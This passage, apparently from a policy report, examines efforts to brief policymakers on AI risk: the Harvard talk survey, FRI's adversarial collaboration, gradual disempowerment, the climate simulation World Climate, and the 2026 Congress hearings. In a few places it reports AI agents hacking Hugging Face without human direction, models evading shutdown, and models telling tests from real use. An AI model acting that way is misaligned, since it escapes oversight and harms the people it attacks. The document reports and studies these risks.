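Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares see the link between confidence and higher estimates as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour is a short time to become surer about a question on which specialists disagree so widely, and the questionnaire did not test what people had learned.

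### How far the Harvard result carries

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median risk estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They also knew which answer the speaker would prefer. The speaker and his interviewer then wrote the study.

People answered the same questions twice in one evening, so they could remember their first answers and decide whether to change them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), another study of attitudes to AI, uses different examples in its two questionnaires. In the first, a city employee uses AI to summarise public feedback for a memo about renovations, and in the second the memo is about budgeting for supplies. This makes it harder to repeat an earlier answer from memory, but the researchers then have to show that the two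 versions are equally demanding.

Because the two Harvard questionnaires were only about an hour apart, the news can't explain the rise. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to Soares's arguments and how much to hearing any confident expert. An hour with a persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction. Nobody questioned the audience again weeks later, so the increase could have disappeared by April.

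The questionnaire had no category for officials, but a typical legislator is probably most like the 15 respondents who had heard only a little about the subject. ControlAI's 45-minute briefings are also nearly as long as the Harvard event, so one meeting could plausibly raise the estimate of a politician who knows little about the subject by about ten points. But a politician who accepts a meeting out of politeness may be less receptive than someone who chooses to spend an evening at a talk about extinction.

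### Eight weeks of debate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran a forecasting tournament that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. Some readers of the results suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments.

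FRI tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, under rules both sides accept. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

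Participants could claim pay for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also did assigned reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists.

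The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These estimates can't be compared with the Harvard audience's 70% because FRI used a much stricter definition. A catastrophe had to wipe out humanity or reduce it to fewer than a million people, or to a tiny economy, for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes power from people but leaves most of them alive would meet the Harvard definition but not FRI's.

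Even the small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

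At the end of the project, each participant wrote down the best arguments on both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues compared these summaries themselves. They found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out at least one argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on the project thought the other side had misunderstood them.

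### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about ten minutes on most questions and an hour on a few.

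Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each answer could be expected to change someone's mind. This depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would shift their view if it happened, so an event that would frighten everyone but almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR (which later investigated the attack on Hugging Face) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test environment.

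One pair of participants, whom FRI gave the aliases Yael and Blake, shows how this works. Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find these abilities. Blake's estimate would stay at about 0.2% whether or not they did. Yael's would rise to 30.5% if they did, widening the gap to about 30 points, and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, narrowing it to about 19. Both thought evaluators probably wouldn't find the abilities, so the gap should shrink on average, but only by about one point, or 5%.

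This pair's agreement would come almost entirely from Yael becoming less worried if years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing. The median sceptic would react to a "yes" more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

The table shows the median answers for six of the questions. The groups' starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk estimate if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk estimate if it does |
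|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
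| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |

Each group would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. Sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became worried, but it would make no difference to the median sceptic if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change as a sign of strong new evidence, rather than planning to copy their friends. A legislator may have similar reasons for taking a warning more seriously from a trusted colleague than from a scientist she has never met.

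The last row of the table shows that the groups disagreed greatly about whether the United States would require tests, yet neither group's median risk estimate depended on the answer. Participants may still have thought testing was useful. Someone imagining a world with compulsory tests might also imagine that something alarming had led to the law, and the added worry could cancel out the reassurance from testing. The test results were a much better crux. A government that pays for careful tests of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would produce evidence that both groups had said they cared about.

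### What has happened to the cruxes since

Most of the questions stay open until 2030 and can be settled earlier only if the forecast event happens. FRI does not seem to have published an official score so far, so any judgment about individual questions is provisional.

The question about disabling an AI system after it seeks power is probably the closest to a "yes". FRI's list of qualifying behaviour includes hacking without human direction, which OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later paused some of its training, but someone would have to decide whether the pause counts as an attempt to disable or destroy a system. Even if it does, the median sceptic had expected to raise their risk estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 30%, so the groups would end up further apart.

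The METR question is harder to settle. Evaluators would have to find all three abilities, but the published findings about the Hugging Face attack mainly concern what the agents did and why. One reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute what "evading shutdown" meant. Two honest judges could disagree about whether the same model can do it, because starting a new copy whenever someone switches one off takes much less skill than breaking into secure private computing centres and running from there.

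The alignment researchers' worry has probably not halved. Soares, one of the five, gave no hint of such a drop in his talk at Harvard. Neel Nanda, another of the five, still puts the risk at 10% or more.

One forecast from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. Kestin and Soares cite 2025 work on systems already good enough to win. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the sceptics' timetables less, but it does not settle most of the dispute, because neither side had expected to learn much about the danger from progress in abilities such as mathematics.

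### Why the gap survived

Any single short-term crux explained only about 5–10% of the disagreement. FRI didn't ask what participants would think if several of the events happened together, so a combination might explain more.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Several sceptics also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone described as a sceptic may therefore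 still want action on AI risk.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics pointed out that extinction would need a long chain of uncertain events, and that people's theories about the distant future are usually wrong. The concerned group thought human survival alongside much more intelligent machines was what needed explaining, since many large animals died out after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper that analyses debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts such disputes by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or moral values. Nearly all of FRI's cruxes concern facts observable by 2030, but the groups' deeper disagreement was about causes and which past cases are a good guide to them.

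A commenter on FRI's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't contain the event. Another commenter thought this was probably right, but replied that if a long argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, it is probably not a good argument. That reply would be stronger if superforecasters had been shown to be accurate on questions like this one. In one large comparison of their accuracy, questions were open for an average of 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

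FRI also chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people. Their lack of agreement isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration, however. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports that, among scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that they now knew when each side's theory held.

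The estimates were also less stable than their decimal places suggest. FRI twice asked concerned participants what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour. Concerned participants had often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them became less worried because of the policy response to GPT-4. Asking officials what would change their minds is still useful, but their answers may be wrong.

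The debate is a poor model for teaching politicians, who can't spend 80 hours on one risk. It does suggest that a briefing's success with newcomers is weak evidence that the same arguments would persuade well-informed critics. The 15 Harvard newcomers may have changed their estimates because the one-hour talk was a large part of everything they had heard about the subject. FRI's participants had already formed their views and heard replies to them. An adviser who has briefed many newcomers could easily overestimate the strength of her case.

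### Experiments with a comparison group

Neither study had a comparison group that heard something else. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers randomly assign messages to participants and then compare the groups' answers. Field tested four short texts this way in a small experiment, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and found no clear effect.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the kinds of harm people named rather than their probability estimates. Before naming possible harms, some participants read stories about AI in healthcare, others also discussed them in an interactive format, and a control group did neither. In the control group, damage to health, loss of a service and loss of privacy made up 79% of the answers. Participants who had discussed the stories named a wider range,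 including political harms that nobody in the other groups mentioned.

The researchers measured this range with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. It was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for those who only read stories and 3.7 for those who discussed them. These values are equivalent to spreading the answers equally over about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm. The experiment wasn't about catastrophes, and a longer list may include harms that will never happen. Still, this kind of measure would suit officials well, because planners need to think of many possible harms and can do so without agreeing on how likely any of them is.

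The best-known experiment on existential-risk messages tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of this objection, in which warnings about extinction lead to hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. It argues in response that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings.

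According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who saw existential-risk messages became more concerned about catastrophes and no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one AI danger must worry less about others. It also suggests that briefing a politician on extinction needn't make them care less about, say, biased hiring software.

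But survey respondents can worry about two things without giving up either, whereas a committee with time for six AI hearings a year has to choose their subjects. A ministry with one team of specialists has the same problem. Raji and Venkatasubramanian's objection to Horizon's funder concerned this limited attention in Congress. To test whether extinction warnings crowd out other subjects there, someone would have to count committee hearings on each subject before and after members heard the warnings.

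## Harms that are gradual or have not happened yet

Many of the harms that worry experts have no memorable example like the one members of Congress saw when an AI model explained how to kidnap one of them. These harms may be spread thinly over many people, appear years after the decisions that caused them, or have no precedent.

Diffuse harm has so many victims or causes that no single event makes it obvious. AI-written scams are an example, because each victim may lose a few hundred pounds and blame their own carelessness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds many documented cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious these crimes are.

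Delayed harm appears long after the choice that led to it. A law firm that expects AI to take over junior work may stop training junior lawyers now, and find in 15 years that nobody has enough experience to check the AI's work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call cutting back early in this way anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

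Researchers can't study past cases of a harm that has never happened. For example, a government that could keep order with automated police and soldiers would be the first that didn't depend on people who might refuse its orders, so historians can't say how often such governments mistreat their citizens.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment would be diffuse, delayed and unprecedented. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this need is easy to miss, because nobody has seen a society without it.

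In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. People earn money by working, and businesses make what those people will buy. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, workers would earn less, and businesses would have less reason to produce things for them. A company that kept people in charge might lose customers to one that didn't, so its directors might follow the trend even if they regretted it.

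States could change in a similar way. Rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Eventually, citizens might be unable to follow the law without an AI's help. Culture would also lose a safeguard. Ideologies that ruin their communities have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies after those communities are gone.

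Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government protected people from the economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue.

This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability, and for a long time it might look like success, with fast economic growth and falling crime. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. An official who relied on wages as an early warning would see them rise for years before the collapse.

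The argument depends heavily on whether AI can replace people in nearly everything. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. A calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate. If some essential work still needs people, they will keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect AI to be different, which justify taking the possibility seriously but are not evidence that the process has begun. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, so they would have trouble answering the parliamentarian who asked ControlAI what he or she could do.

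### A slow build-up with a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. In "decisive" risk, an extremely powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller kinds of damage weaken society until it can't withstand a shock. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

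Her scenario for accumulative risk is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyber attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

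Unlike the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, this one includes an alarming event, but the event comes when little time is left to prepare. Investigators might blame the hackers, although a society with a stronger economy and more trust in its institutions might have recovered from the same attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. COVID-19 is good evidence that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that the world couldn't recover from one.

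*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both accounts also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That may not hold, because mass unemployment and political unrest could cut off the investment, electricity or public consent that AI development needs.

If Kasirzadeh is right, governments could overlook a growing danger even if they monitored every part of it. One agency might track privacy, another unemployment and a third cyber attacks, with nobody responsible for tracking how the three interact. She proposes a network of monitoring bodies that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Her account also suggests that the two subjects in the dispute over Horizon's funder may be less separate than they seemed, because the manipulation and bias that critics wanted Congress to address could be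 early stages of a catastrophe.

### Why these harms are hard to take in

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember an example. This is a reasonable shortcut for floods, but it fails for events that have never happened. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, describe a similar problem with counting past cases. However high the risk of human extinction is, people will always count zero past extinctions, because they could not have survived one.

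Distant outcomes also feel abstract. An official who hears that AI might weaken democracy by 2060 can't picture a specific victim and has no deadline for acting. If she finds today's chatbots unimpressive, as some British parliamentarians did, she has to imagine much more capable AI before she can consider how it would affect society.

Even an official who understands the danger may gain little from preventing it. Suppose a minister spends £50 million retraining workers whose jobs AI would otherwise have eliminated ten years later. Voters see the spending now but never see the redundancies it prevented, and any credit goes to a successor. A minister who spends the same money helping workers after a factory closes can meet them on camera.

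### What people who govern new technologies told researchers

Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people whose work covered AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes. They were about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well existing institutions would deal with them. Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

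The scepticism was about governments' readiness, not the risks. One person who had written AI policy wasn't sure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. Several interviewees expected reform only after a disaster, a focusing event that draws the public and officials to a problem at the same time. In late 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, a senior government adviser feared that proper preparation for pandemics would come only after something had happened, when it would be too late.

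Nathan and Hyams use the term "realism" for the interviewees' awareness of political limits. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as out of the ordinary. A civil servant at an international body said that colleagues respond to the news cycle and compete with rival agencies for money. A former government researcher explained short-term thinking more sympathetically, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". Several interviewees distrusted grand designs for new institutions and preferred to build on existing ones. That approach makes it easier to get something done, but a threat that no existing department handles may get no attention.

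The interviewees still thought that one well-placed person could have influence, especially by choosing the right words before political parties take sides. One warned that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like ordinary policy. Another persuaded a congressional staffer to take one such risk seriously and helped change a few words in a directive to direct a significant amount of money to ethics research. The interviewee said the member of Congress neither understood nor cared about the issue. Surveying that member would have shown no change in understanding, even though the policy had changed.

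Many interviewees were most hopeful about governance outside government, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and pressure from investors and research funders. They wanted to reward scientists for working on safety, because other work usually does more for profits and university careers. But the director of one non-profit warned that strict rules in one place might drive businesses elsewhere.

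Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and recommendations, and they don't claim that this sample represents all policymakers. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released. Their comparison with climate change is still useful to anyone planning a briefing. Many senior officials have accepted climate science for years without acting decisively on it. If the same happens with AI, explaining the danger better will make little difference unless the way officials get funding, attention and credit also changes.

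### How the International AI Safety Report handles uncertainty

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI to give them a shared account of the evidence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early version by 75 experts, often gives no confident view because scientists were still working towards a consensus. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the February 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues had full control of the text and made no specific policy recommendations.

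The contributors disagree with one another about AI. The writing group includes Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, as well as Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal" technology. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, the critic of AI Impacts' survey. A minister would therefore find it hard to dismiss the result as the work of one camp, though not every contributor agrees with all of it.

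Bengio and colleagues separate harms that are already occurring from those that are more uncertain but could be severe, and they point out gaps in the evidence. They write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They don't choose between these paths. To illustrate this range, the 2026 edition of their report uses scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

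Their stated aim is to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

AI companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when tests could not rule out that some new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards when they released their models, without waiting for proof that the danger was real. Waiting also doesn't always produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability before release.

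An edition also can't cover events after its publication. An official who relied only on the February edition in autumn 2026 would not have known about the attack on Hugging Face.

### The cost of acting on speculation

Opponents of early action can point out that precautions have drawbacks too. A rule aimed at the wrong harm uses up inspectors' time, may keep a useful medical tool off the market, and can be hard to repeal once an agency or industry depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI would often mean giving up benefits, and add that the larger the benefits, the harder companies will try to get around the limits. Amodei also says that a pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to study.

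Whether to act before a harm is proven depends on how likely the harm is, how much it would cost, how much prevention costs, and how likely proof is to come too late. Suppose ministers think there is a 5% chance that an AI harm is real, that it would cost £100 billion, and that a £2 billion programme would certainly prevent it. If they wait for proof, they spend nothing in the 95% of cases where the harm isn't real. Suppose that when it is real, proof comes too late half the time. The average cost of waiting is then 5% × (½ × £100 billion + ½ × £2 billion), or £2.55 billion, so acting now is slightly cheaper at £2 billion.

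But ministers who act early know less about the problem, so their programme may fail. If it has a 50% chance of working, the average cost of acting now rises to £4.5 billion (£2 billion + 5% × 50% × £100 billion), and waiting becomes the better choice.

Gradual disempowerment increases the risks of both waiting for proof and acting early. Proof is more likely to come too late, because the harm itself would reduce people's power to correct it. An early programme is also more likely to fail, because nobody knows exactly what to prevent. Measurement is a sensible early step because it costs little and gives later decisions a better basis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Sceptics could support this too, since their case would be stronger if these figures barely changed.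 However, nobody knows what level of any of these measures would indicate danger.

### World Climate: seeing the results of a decision

Climate science teachers also have to explain a diffuse and delayed problem. In the World Climate simulation, participants represent countries at United Nations climate talks, and a computer model calculates how their pledges would affect the planet. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries took part between August 2015 and May 2018 (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018, *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*).

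A session lasts one and a half to three hours. Participants join one of six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries, or other developing countries. The facilitator, who plays a senior UN official, explains the science and asks the delegations to keep warming well below 2 °C by 2100. Each delegation decides how its fossil-fuel emissions will change, what it will do about forests, and how much money it will give to a climate fund or request from it.

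After the first round of negotiations, each delegation announces its pledge in a short speech. The facilitator enters the pledges into the climate model C-ROADS, which shows the expected temperature and sea level in about a second. In the organisers' experience, the first pledges always fall short, often leading to warming of about 3.3 °C. Participants ask why, negotiate again and see the new result. The session ends with a discussion of what happened.

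Many people are surprised that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps rising after emissions start to fall. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub. If 10 litres a minute flow in and 5 flow out, and the tap is turned down to 8, the water still rises by 3 litres a minute. It stops rising only when the tap is down to 5. Officials could make the same mistake about AI. If a government slows the transfer of decisions to AI systems, the total number it has handed over will still grow each year.

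### What the participants learned

Rooney-Varga and colleagues studied 39 World Climate sessions in eight countries between September 2015 and October 2017, with 2,042 participants. They asked participants to complete questionnaires shortly before and after the session. Only 858 of them (42%) were new to World Climate and returned two questionnaires that were complete enough and that the researchers could match.

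The table shows average results. Effect size is the change divided by the typical spread of answers, and the researchers treat 0.3 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that humans are the main cause of climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understood how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of the effects of climate change (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
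| Sense of urgency (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The improvement in understanding accumulation is the most impressive result, because it concerns a specific mistake that even highly educated people make. But half of the participants still got accumulation wrong afterwards.

Among the third who felt least urgency beforehand, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while the most worried third barely changed. As in the Harvard study, high scores had little room to rise. Part of the difference may also be statistical, since people who happen to give unusually low answers once tend to give more typical ones the next time, even if they have learned nothing.

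World Climate was also effective with people whose politics might have made them resist it. In the United States, 40% of participants opposed government regulation of free markets. At the start, they knew less about the causes of climate change and felt less urgency than those who favoured regulation, but they gained at least as much.

Participants whose sense of urgency or hope grew more also tended to report a larger increase in their intention to act. Gains in knowledge had no significant link with intention. This finding is useful to campaigners, but it should worry anyone who wants officials to judge AI risk well, because an exercise could make people more eager to act without improving their reasons. Rooney-Varga and colleagues measured all these changes at the same time, so they can't show that urgency caused the intention, and enjoying the exercise might have raised several of the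 answers at once.

The researchers had no comparison group that attended a lecture on the same subject, and the first questionnaire may itself have made people think harder about climate change. They recorded what participants said they would do but didn't check whether participants did it. Several of the researchers had helped to develop C-ROADS, and some ran sessions. They dealt with self-selection better than most organisers do, because about 44% of participants had to attend as part of an unrelated course or programme, and their gains were similar to those of the volunteers.

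Most participants were students and educators, so the study is weak evidence of how a minister would respond. Policymakers have used C-ROADS, but Rooney-Varga and colleagues didn't test what policymakers learned from it. A climate negotiator, for example, might already understand accumulation and spend the session practising tactics instead.

### What an AI version would lack

C-ROADS closely reproduces climate data since 1850, and its projections to 2100 closely match those of much larger climate models. Participants who doubt an assumption, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, can change it and run the model again. If a delegation complains that its pledge should have achieved more, the facilitator can show the calculation.

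No comparable model exists for AI. In Intelligence Rising, dice and a facilitator's judgement determine whether a new system is safe. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, AI abilities grow at a pace the designers chose. Players who dislike the result can reasonably attribute it to the designers' opinions.

Climate modellers can add up emissions in tonnes, but AI researchers have no agreed unit for human influence or for how dangerous an AI model is. They also have no past AI catastrophe to check their predictions against. A model of gradual disempowerment would also have to predict how voters, companies and governments react to one another over decades, whereas World Climate needs to calculate only the physics because its players make the political decisions.

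Researchers have begun to describe the links. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which more capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. The flowchart puts the causes in order, but an exercise would also need estimates of how much a tax or a training scheme changes the outcome. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations of how AI's effects reinforce one another, and says researchers would have to check them against historical data and controlled experiments.

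Until then, an exercise could use a smaller model whose arithmetic everyone accepts. Suppose finance officials manage a country with £600 billion in wages, taxed at 30%, and £400 billion in profits, taxed at 15%. The government collects £240 billion, a quarter of it from profits. Each year, automation turns 3% of the remaining wages into profits, while the economy stays the same size. After ten years, revenue is about £216 billion, a fall of roughly 1% a year, which officials would not treat as a crisis in any single budget.

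The officials might close the budget gap by raising the tax on profits to about 19%. About 45% of revenue would then come from profits, so the government would depend less on its workers. Players who doubted the 3% could change it, as they can change the assumptions in C-ROADS. But no accepted model predicts whether a government with that budget would start to neglect its workers, so the facilitator would still have to decide that.

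## The US Congress in 2026: learning from incidents and warnings

For three years, members of the US Congress had heard experts describe AI systems that might escape human control. A small but real example occurred in July 2026, and in September a researcher's resignation led members to argue publicly about human extinction. By early December they had proposed many bills, but neither chamber seems to have held a recorded vote on one about catastrophic AI risk.

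### The Insight Forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate's Democratic majority, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" in 2023. Senators heard from technology executives and other invited experts, without reporters or the public present. The forum on 6 December was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, gave that forum a sceptical written statement. She listed three ways a vastly more capable AI could in theory destroy humanity: by accident, through deliberate misuse, or by upsetting the balance between states. In her example of the third, an AI system makes nuclear war more likely by assessing a rival's ability to strike back.

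She complained mainly about language. Phrases such as "God-like AI" reminded her of the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, which did not happen. But physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as violent for billions of years, and AI researchers have no comparable record.

Because senators couldn't know which experts were right about the risk, Omaar suggested an institute that would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it and prepare a response in case anyone built it. She modeled the idea on the search for extraterrestrial life. She was more doubtful about an international scientific panel, because research on AI safety was so new that any consensus might be brittle.

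In 2024 Schumer's working group published a report recommending that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing and safeguarding AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the report says little about guardrails. They add that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed while Schumer was majority leader, despite bipartisan support.

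Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because reporters and voters couldn't follow the proposals or see why they mattered. They had objected to the private format in June 2023, so they aren't neutral judges of it. Schumer's office published written statements such as Omaar's, but these don't show how senators responded or whether anyone changed their mind.

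### The House roundtable in April

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. AP reported that members' concerns varied widely. One feared that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the US military use lethal force. A third asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Many were anxious about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted because of its apparent ability to break into banks and government agencies.

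Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

Crane asked the right question for a legislator who wants to learn, but he needed reasons as well as an answer. A second witness who disagreed with Atkinson could have explained which of his assumptions she rejected, but so many members raised separate subjects that they had little time for that. At this session, three months before the Hugging Face attack, some members of both parties were worried about disaster. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire" and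 had no faith that Congress would act in time.

### The July intrusion

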